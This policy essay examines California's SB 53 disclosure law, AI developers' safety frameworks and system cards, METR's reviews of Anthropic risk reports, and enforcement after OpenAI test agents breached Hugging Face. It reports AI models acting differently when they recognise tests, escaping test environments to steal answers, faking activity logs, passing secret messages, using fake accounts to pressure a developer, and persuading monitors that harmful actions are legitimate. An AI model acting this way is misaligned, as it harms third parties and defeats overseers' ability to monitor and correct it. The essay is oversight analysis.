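xAI's framework offers better evidence of the law's influence, because xAI made changes to it that are hard to explain without SB 53. In a new version published two days before the law took effect, xAI (2025) said the framework complies with the statute and quoted the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. The August version had focused on events with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the new one uses California's lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. xAI also added a review of catastrophic risks before extensive internal use, which the law requires a framework to cover.

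The new version kept the 50% limit on the rate of lying on MASK, and from January 1 xAI was legally required to follow it. Grok 4.20 met the limit with a lying rate of 27% on a modified version of the test, although xAI did not run the test on the mode in which several copies of the model work together.

Six months later, on June 30, xAI (2026) brought into effect a new framework with no numerical limit for MASK or for restricted biology and chemistry questions. xAI promises instead to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The new framework also explains more fully how the company identifies risks and adds a category for harmful manipulation. But a prosecutor could have compared a score of 63% with the old limit of 50%, and would find it much harder to prove that xAI did not really consider a risk acceptable.

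We would expect this if a binding framework encourages companies to promise less, but there are other possible explanations. xAI took much of the new wording from the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have rewritten the document mainly for European officials. The old MASK limit was also poor, and a company could have good reasons to drop it.

Grok 4.5 came out eight days after the change. Its reported dishonesty rate was 0.67%, but this can't be compared with Grok 4's 43% because SpaceXAI had stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. The company described the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It also called the model's knowledge of dangerous biology "sub-threshold", without giving a threshold in either the card or the framework.

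## Whether published safety reports show how safe a model is

Grok 4.5's system card did not state a threshold for dangerous biological capabilities, so readers could not tell how close the model had come to it. Better system cards give the threshold, but readers still have to trust several judgements that connect a test score to a claim about safety. A detailed card is fairly good evidence of what a developer measured but much weaker evidence that the model is safe, especially if the model may have recognised the tests.

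### From a virus test to a danger level

For its coronavirus test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI published both the model's score and the score that would have pointed to the Critical level. Astra scored 0.42 at predicting how well bat viruses would enter mammals' cells, well below the warning score of 0.75.

The Critical level covers much more than predicting cell entry. Under OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, a model is Critical for biology if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. Predicting cell entry is only one step in designing a virus, and a model that does it badly might still plan the laboratory work well. OpenAI also tested Astra working alone, whereas an expert working with Astra could discard its bad predictions.

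Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. The "helpful-only" version of Astra scored only slightly higher, at 0.45, so refusals had barely lowered the original model's score. But a model can also score poorly because it lacks specialised software, time or repeated attempts, and an attacker might spend months finding out what helps. In December 2025, seven of the twelve companies with safety frameworks, including OpenAI, stated in those frameworks that they would try to elicit a model's full capabilities.

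A score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same test. On the easier test, about errors in laboratory procedures, Astra beat the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts by 12 percentage points. With 156 questions, the typical chance error in Astra's score is about four points, which probably doesn't explain the lead. The experts' figure is less certain, because the 80th percentile of 12 people is close to the third-highest score, and a different choice of experts could easily have changed it. A model that spots mistakes in a written procedure better than an expert may also still be unable to guide a novice through carrying it out.

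OpenAI chose 0.75 partly by asking outside experts. The figure remains an informed guess, because nobody can safely test it by giving people who want to design viruses one model that scores 0.75 and another that scores 0.6. It is still an improvement on early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on all four of its biology tests and matched or beat experts on three. OpenAI described its models then as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but did not explain what result would have shown that they already could.

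Finally, OpenAI decided what Astra's score meant. The score of 0.42 is far below the danger sign of 0.75, so modest errors at any of these steps probably would not change the answer. But if a future model scored 0.7, slightly better elicitation might take it past the danger sign.

Other tests have become too easy to show what a model cannot do. In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly (METR, 2026). It could not find one, and Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

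METR had some grounds for this, since the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, made poor choices in a more open-ended research task, and seemed to be roughly on the trend set by earlier models. Anthropic also supplied a little extra evidence. But METR's summary gives no human baseline for the 38 tasks, and METR said that a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic's own best tests of this kind had also become too easy. When tests are too easy, the safety claim depends mostly on expert judgement, even if the card contains many numbers.

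### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour have an additional problem, which is that the model may act differently when it realises that someone is testing it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 2% of test runs. A successor that behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests will misbehave in only 0.5%. The developer could truthfully report that misbehaviour in testing had fallen by three-quarters, although the new model misbehaves just as often in real tasks.

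A dispute about Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to tell why one model behaves better than another in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute each investigated, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the evaluation.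 Someone who sees only the models' scores in a system card would find it even harder to tell which explanation is right.

Believing that a situation is a test could also make a model behave worse. In the four earlier incidents in which Claude models entered outside companies' systems, the instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would avoid elsewhere, so some alarming test results may overstate the danger in ordinary use. (The systems Claude entered were real, whatever it believed.)

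In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it thought that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened Anthropic's assessment, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that developers cannot include in a safety report published on launch day.

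In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes. The warning is honest, but readers cannot tell from it how much to discount the results.

### What better reports would contain

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published by AI Lab Watch in June 2025, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their tests of dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch found that models often seemed to do well on these tests, yet the companies usually did not explain why the results indicated safety, especially for biological threats and cyberattacks. It also thought that the companies had made too little effort to draw out their models' abilities, and had published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

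Two months later, McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They thought existing reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the tests. The standard's 28 criteria fall into six categories: the threat a test relates to, how testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. The paper also gives example answers to show developers what a very good report would look like.

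*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with these criteria. The developers wrote those reports before the standard existed, so the comparison shows ordinary practice but cannot show whether companies would follow the standard if asked.

STREAM would help readers follow the steps from Astra's score to its danger level. But its criteria cover only how a test is reported, so readers would still have to judge the quality of the test themselves. A developer could meet all 28 criteria with a clear account of a poor test, just as xAI clearly stated a limit for lying on MASK that critics found absurd. Two developers could also follow STREAM but use different tests, so their results would still be hard to compare.

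*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar checklist for auditors. Its six headings are the auditor's identity, the scope of the evaluation, the methods, the auditor's access and other resources, the integrity of the process, and how the work was reviewed. Most existing reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

These details can change how a reader interprets an outside evaluation. METR (2026) gave several of them in its contribution to the system card for Mythos 5.1. As with Mythos 5.2, METR worked unpaid and Anthropic could edit its text. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. These details show that METR formed an independent judgement from evidence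 that was mostly not independent. If the card had said only "METR evaluated the model", it would have suggested a stronger evaluation than the one METR carried out.

### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allows a comparison between what the public can learn and what an outsider can learn in confidence. The 186-page report covers several models. One section is about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues there that its models probably cannot do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from much of the misalignment that remained. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low, one step up from "very low" in its previous report.

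Three METR researchers reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and improved a method, but kept all its conclusions.

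METR agreed that the risk was low on July 15, 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The public might reasonably take "low" to mean that Anthropic had the problem under control. If METR is right, the rating could become wrong as soon as Anthropic builds a much more capable model.

METR also doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk if there had been one. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, an article for a Japanese news site, Anthropic had used a benchmark of secretive abilities to judge whether a model could get past the company's internal monitoring. METR considered this a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself, because it missed tactics such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate.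 Models later used such tactics in real incidents. Some of those incidents also involved severe misalignment that appeared only in particular circumstances and that nobody had known about. Anthropic had argued that such cases were unlikely, and METR thought the incidents cast doubt on that whole argument.

The internal version contained examples of worrying behaviour by earlier models and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. It also wanted Anthropic to attack its own monitoring from end to end and consider how a model might corrupt the company's internal decisions about safety.

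The withheld examples did not change METR's overall rating. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same rating while trusting the monitoring too much.

### The limits of confidential review

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR internal training measurements, benchmark scores for unreleased models and time with researchers, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

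In its public risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up that fell short of a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the private figures. The public statement was consistent with these estimates, but it would have led many readers to think the speed-up was well below 2x, though Anthropic's own staff did not think so.

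METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR could publish that verdict but not much of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see what is missing. But they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

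Some redactions matter more than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a confidential pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A short statement like this is very useful to readers, but a developer cannot credibly make one about its own report.

Confidential review also depends on the reviewer's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, overly close ties, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR works unpaid but uses access and computing credit that companies provide, according to its *How we recommend assessing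 risks of loss of control*.

These are reasonable concerns, though METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic counts against the idea that it approves whatever it reads. METR's formal position also improved on October 15, when Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get nearly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic would no longer be able to veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain kinds of information, and it decides what those categories cover. METR can then tell the public how much access it had. Anthropic offered these terms voluntarily, and no law requires other developers to match them.

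### How often outsiders disagree

METR and SecureBio have reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports at least six times since October 2025. The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The sharpest disagreement came in May 2026, when METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected, among other things, to Anthropic's reliance on a survey of its own staff.

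| Date | Reviewer | Subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | METR | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| March 2026 | METR | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but thought awareness of tests might have hidden misbehaviour |
| May 2026 | METR | Automated research, February report | Found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion |
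| July 2026 | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons, February report | Agreed with Anthropic's ratings for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| October 2026 | METR | Misalignment, August report | Agreed, but doubted that the methods would detect a higher risk |
| November 2026 | METR | Automated research, August report | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

The reviewers accepted Anthropic's risk rating in five of six cases. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic, but the sample is very small. Even if it were random, the true share of ratings that a reviewer would reject could be from under 1% to about 64% (95% confidence interval). It isn't random, because all six cases concern one company that invited the scrutiny, and a company with worse reports would be less likely to do so. It is also easier to agree that a risk is low while models are still too weak to do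 much damage.

### False assurance or a start for critics

The last column of that table gives some support to the view that developers' reports create false assurance, because METR often accepted Anthropic's rating while rejecting part of the argument for it. Readers of the public report see precise scores and a calm conclusion, but can't easily tell which steps in the argument are weak. A correct rating based on a faulty argument is also little help in assessing the next model. For example, if risk is low only because a model is not very capable, good results from the safeguards this year are weak evidence that they will hold next year.

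Defenders of disclosure can answer that outsiders found many of these problems because there was a report to read. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picked out several other unflattering admissions. Anthropic had let its grading of models affect their written reasoning, which could teach a model to write acceptable reasoning whatever it was doing. It had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had left some unrestricted AI agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

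Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose mistakes that the company has missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real systems. It discovered a fourth in August while preparing transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

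Both sides are right, but about different readers. A specialist can use even a poor report to find contradictions, missing baselines and changes since the last model. A business customer or legislator who skips to the conclusion may well end up more confident than the evidence justifies. A report's value to these readers depends on the criticism it attracts from specialists, who have given Anthropic's reports far more attention than most.

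A fairly simple study could show how misleading the public versions are. Reviewers with full internal access would take a random sample of reports from every large developer and rate each model's risk twice, first after reading the public version and again after seeing everything else. If the two ratings rarely differed, published reports would deserve more trust than critics give them, but if the second was often higher, it would be hard to deny that the reports give false assurance. Even if thirty reviews produced no changes in rating, the true rate of changes could still be as high as about 10%, but the leading developers release enough models to reach thirty reviews within a couple of years. Illinois's compulsory audits could supply some of the data from 2028 if auditors record their own view of the risk as well as whether the company followed its own rules.

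## Whether disclosure laws can be enforced

When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, it used older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A state official had already said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. A watchdog group's accusation that OpenAI ignored its own safety framework falls much more clearly under SB 53, but only the attorney general can take it to court.

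### Twelve missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirement for a safety framework. The company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk and apply the safeguards specified for that tier.

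Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found none of these tiers in three system cards. The cards covered the GPT-5.6 preview in June, its full release in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. With four risks for each release, twelve tiers are missing.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

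This reply works fairly well for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and a judge might accept that rating as the promised assessment under another name. But readers still can't tell which tier "Critical" corresponds to or which of the promised safeguards applied.

The reply is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI tested how Astra behaved when it encountered a blocked task or a tempting target, and it could argue that those tests were its assessment. But the card has no section on loss of control and does not assign a tier based on the results.

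OpenAI could also say that it assigned the tiers privately, since a promise to assign a tier is not necessarily a promise to publish it. That would answer the charge that it ignored its framework, but a tier for loss of control would probably be one of the assessment results that SB 53 requires in a transparency report. OpenAI could probably keep the tier for harmful manipulation private, because that risk falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

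On the published evidence, the Midas Project has a plausible case, particularly on loss of control. OpenAI may have records that rebut it, and no court has ruled on the question. The missing tiers matter because OpenAI's agents attacked another company in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.6, which made loss of control the risk on which the public most needed an assessment that summer.

### The reward for promising less

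Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose ..." OpenAI faces this accusation because it made a promise that outsiders could check. If it had promised only to assess risks "appropriately", they could not have shown that tiers were missing.

Disclosure laws can also discourage testing. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that if a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, the company gains by assessing less. SB 53's rule on internal use has this weakness, since large developers must send the state a summary of "any" assessment they make.

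Frameworks may have become harder to enforce. After SB 53 took effect, xAI dropped its numerical limits and Anthropic softened its pledge to pause, though both had other possible reasons. OpenAI did the opposite, at least on paper, by adding a loss-of-control category in May, and several companies now describe their methods more fully. Frameworks seem to be getting longer while containing fewer limits that a prosecutor could compare with a test score, but these examples come from too few companies to establish a trend.

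OpenAI's reply also points to another way a company can promise less, by keeping its detailed rules in one document and publishing a second, more general one to satisfy the law. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts under SB 53, OpenAI could weaken the Preparedness Framework without having to publish a justification within 30 days. California could prevent this by treating both documents as binding, but OpenAI would then have a reason to put less in either. Ziosi and colleagues list how much detail frameworks should include among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

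### Which words the Hugging Face attack failed to meet

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could hack. It had turned off some of their safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, got online through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

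The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's tests. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI took responsibility on July 21.

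At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His office later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow's reported remarks do not identify which part of the definition of a critical safety incident the attack failed to meet, but Arnold and Llerena had gone through the definition in July. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so the attack could only qualify as the kind of incident in which a model deceives its developer. An incident of that kind must meet all three parts of its definition.

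| What the definition requires | Whether the attack met it |
|---|---|
| The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Probably. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs |
| This happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour | Arguably. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not whether the agents would escape and attack a real company |
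| The way it happens shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed. The agents attacked without supervision but did little damage |

The evidence on deception became stronger after the hearing. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The details about messages and logs came from a late-August report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation.

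The main obstacle was therefore probably the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk." Arnold and Llerena thought it the hardest part to satisfy, because a breach with little financial damage and no injuries is far from 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. There is also a reasonable argument that the incident did qualify, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. California's reading is defensible, but a company that wanted to report the attack could easily have justified doing so.

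A developer also has to judge how much an incident raises catastrophic risk to know whether it must report the incident. Arnold and Llerena object that the state needs reports to help make such judgements. They would require developers to report loss of control or stolen models even when nobody has been harmed.

SB 53 would not have sped up the first public news of this attack. OpenAI disclosed it five days after Hugging Face did, well within the law's 15-day limit. But voluntary disclosure worked less well for other incidents. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The METR and Redwood investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded.

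On August 21, OpenAI proposed extending California's SB 53 to models in training and testing, although it had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Under the proposal, developers would monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

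That wording would probably have covered Hugging Face. It might not cover the hijacking of a public website if no confidential information was at risk. It would also leave out the incident in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company, because no other organisation was involved. The proposal came in the last days of the legislative session. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom was still recommending wider incident reporting in November, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly on Newsom's recommendations in January.

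### A lawsuit under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta could investigate the attack without a reportable incident. He opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, 76 days after Hugging Face announced the breach. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

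California Attorney General Bonta sued on November 16. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other statute allows the state to act against a public nuisance, which is something that interferes with rights shared by a community. Neither the title page nor the opening summary mentions SB 53. The main claims do not depend on SB 53, but it could still play a part because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice.

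Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of the rest. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

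OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said in a statement that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the lawsuit's allegations.

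Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, which supports Pusateri's point about other companies but doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, because OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company did not interfere with rights the whole community shares. The state will need to show a continuing danger to everyone who depends on connected computers.

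The older laws give Bonta remedies beyond the penalties in SB 53. He wants court orders that make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. For a company that trains new models every few months, an order about how it tests them could matter more than a fine.

SB 53 may still help in cases like this, because a claim of deception needs a public statement to compare with what the company did. Large developers have to publish such statements and keep the unredacted versions, so an investigator with a subpoena can ask for both. Specific statements are the most useful, because courts often dismiss vague claims as sales talk. A company that makes its framework vaguer therefore also gives future plaintiffs less to use.

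States without a frontier AI law can bring similar cases. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's deceptive-practices and nuisance laws over different harms, including minors becoming addicted to ChatGPT. The Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, whereas SB 53's fines apply only to companies.

Bonta also has influence over OpenAI through an October 2025 agreement that allowed the company to restructure. According to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, the agreement gave OpenAI's nonprofit parent a year to add a director who was not also on the for-profit company's board. The parent did so about six weeks early. The campaigners call this the bare minimum, but OpenAI kept a promise that had a deadline, a clear test and an official who could enforce it.

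### Fines measured in hours

The table shows how little SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would cost large developers.

| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time needed to take in $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | 26 minutes |

Suppose Larkfield's revenue is $500 million a year, or about $9.6 million a week. Its framework commits it to finish Heron's biology tests before release, which would take another week. If the delay would cost even a quarter of a week's revenue, or $2.4 million, breaking the promise and paying the maximum fine of $1 million would be cheaper. If Larkfield also puts the chance of a fine at only one in four, the expected penalty is $250,000.

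Prosecutors could seek a larger total fine by counting more violations. If each of OpenAI's twelve missing tiers were a separate violation, the maximum would be $12 million. That is 2.4% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, but 0.06% for one with $20 billion in revenue. SB 53 links the size of a fine to the severity of the violation, so a judge might well treat the missing tiers in one system card as a single mistake and set a fine far below the maximum.

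The maximum unfair-competition penalty is even smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the total can grow much faster. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication, such as a brochure, as a separate violation. OpenAI's public statements about safety reached a huge audience, so how a court counted violations could matter far more than the $2,500 limit.

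The fines are therefore unlikely to deter a rich company on their own. An official finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could cost it more, because business customers, investors and other plaintiffs could use the finding in court. This deterrent depends on the state making such findings.

### Who would notice a violation

The Midas Project found the missing tiers by reading public documents. Outsiders can usually discover this kind of violation, where a company fails to publish something it promised, but they have much more trouble finding out whether a published statement is true. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

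The state has some capacity to investigate. Hirst and Hossain report in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* that Bonta's office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The complaint against OpenAI names eight lawyers besides Bonta, a serious commitment to one case that also suggests his office could run only a few such cases at once. The office that receives incident reports was set up to handle emergencies, not to audit AI companies, though it has hired at least one specialist in AI policy.

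The state also can't quickly adapt SB 53 to new kinds of incident. Earlier drafts let the attorney general revise key definitions by regulation, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that legislators removed this power. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, so when the Hugging Face attack exposed the gap in the reporting rule, nobody in the executive branch could rewrite the definition.

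Employees could tell officials what officials cannot see for themselves. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections and weakened other safeguards that critics had wanted.

SB 53's main whistleblower protection probably wouldn't cover an engineer who maintains OpenAI's servers and noticed in May that test agents were reaching the internet, because the engineer's job isn't to manage safety risks. California's general whistleblower law might, but it requires reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law, and the state later said that the attack was not reportable under SB 53. The engineer could argue that breaking into another company's computers is illegal under other laws. But it is unsettled whether a developer is responsible when its model does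 this without instructions, and most people would want a clearer answer before risking their job.

A safety researcher whose job was to monitor those agents would be in a stronger position, especially if OpenAI had broken a specific promise in its framework. The narrow definition of an incident and the vagueness of frameworks leave employees with fewer clear violations to report, which weakens whistleblower protection as well as enforcement.

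More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter calling for slower development, so many are willing to speak out. But the letter is about the industry's direction and gives investigators little evidence of any particular breach. Whistleblowers' reports to the state are confidential, so the state may have received some that the public doesn't know about. The public has learned about OpenAI's incidents mostly from the company's own reports, Hugging Face, METR, journalists and Bonta's investigation.

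### What would show that the law works

California's first annual report on critical safety incidents, due from January 2027, will be an early test of enforcement. If the state received no incident reports in a year when one company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, the definition of a critical safety incident is probably too narrow. A few reports would be harder to interpret, since CalMatters notes that companies may have anything they describe as a trade secret removed, even from the versions that legislators see. It would help if the state published how many reports of each kind it received and how many it rejected as below the threshold.

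A public decision on the Midas Project's allegation would also be useful either way. If Bonta found a violation, other companies would learn that they must follow the details of their frameworks. If he accepted OpenAI's explanation and published his reasons, they would learn what counts as an adequate assessment. If he stayed silent, they would conclude that they can probably ignore commitments they find inconvenient.

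Researchers could test whether SB 53 leads developers to promise less by counting the checkable commitments, such as numerical limits, deadlines and named tests, in each version of every large developer's framework. If the count rose or stayed level after January 2026, fears of empty frameworks would look exaggerated. If it fell mainly at companies the law covers, and not at similar companies it does not cover, the law would be a likely cause. Any such comparison would be rough because there are few companies to compare.

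The state could also compare a random sample of published reports with the unredacted versions and the underlying test records. Under current law it would probably have to open an investigation to get the records, but even a few checks a year would make false statements riskier. The most convincing evidence would be a company delaying a profitable release because its framework required it, with dated records showing that the company had considered weakening the framework and decided against it.

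## What mandatory disclosure costs

Opponents of disclosure laws raise five main objections, and the evidence for them varies a great deal. The free-speech objection has the strongest support, because federal judges have already blocked parts of similar laws. The objection about secrets has the next strongest, because companies have withheld material that readers needed. Conflicts between state laws are real but small so far. Even opponents' estimates of the paperwork cost are low, and the argument about China has almost no evidence when a law requires only publication.

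### Paperwork and training bills

The closest official estimate comes from a rule the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies (Rinehart, 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). That is about 333 hours per company if all 15 had to report, or 1,000 if only five did.

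Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that its figure was much too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and the highest answer, from Claude, was 1,140 hours in the first year. None of these is a careful measurement, and official estimates have a poor record too. In 2018, US government auditors found one official estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

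Training a frontier model costs far more than disclosure. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, calls training two frontier models a "billion dollar undertaking", or about $500 million each.

| Estimate of yearly reporting cost | Cost per company | Share of a $500 million training bill |
|---|---|---|
| 333 hours at the official wage for lawyers ($100.61) | $33,500 | 0.007% |
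| 1,140 hours at a contract engineer's rate ($395) | $450,000 | 0.09% |
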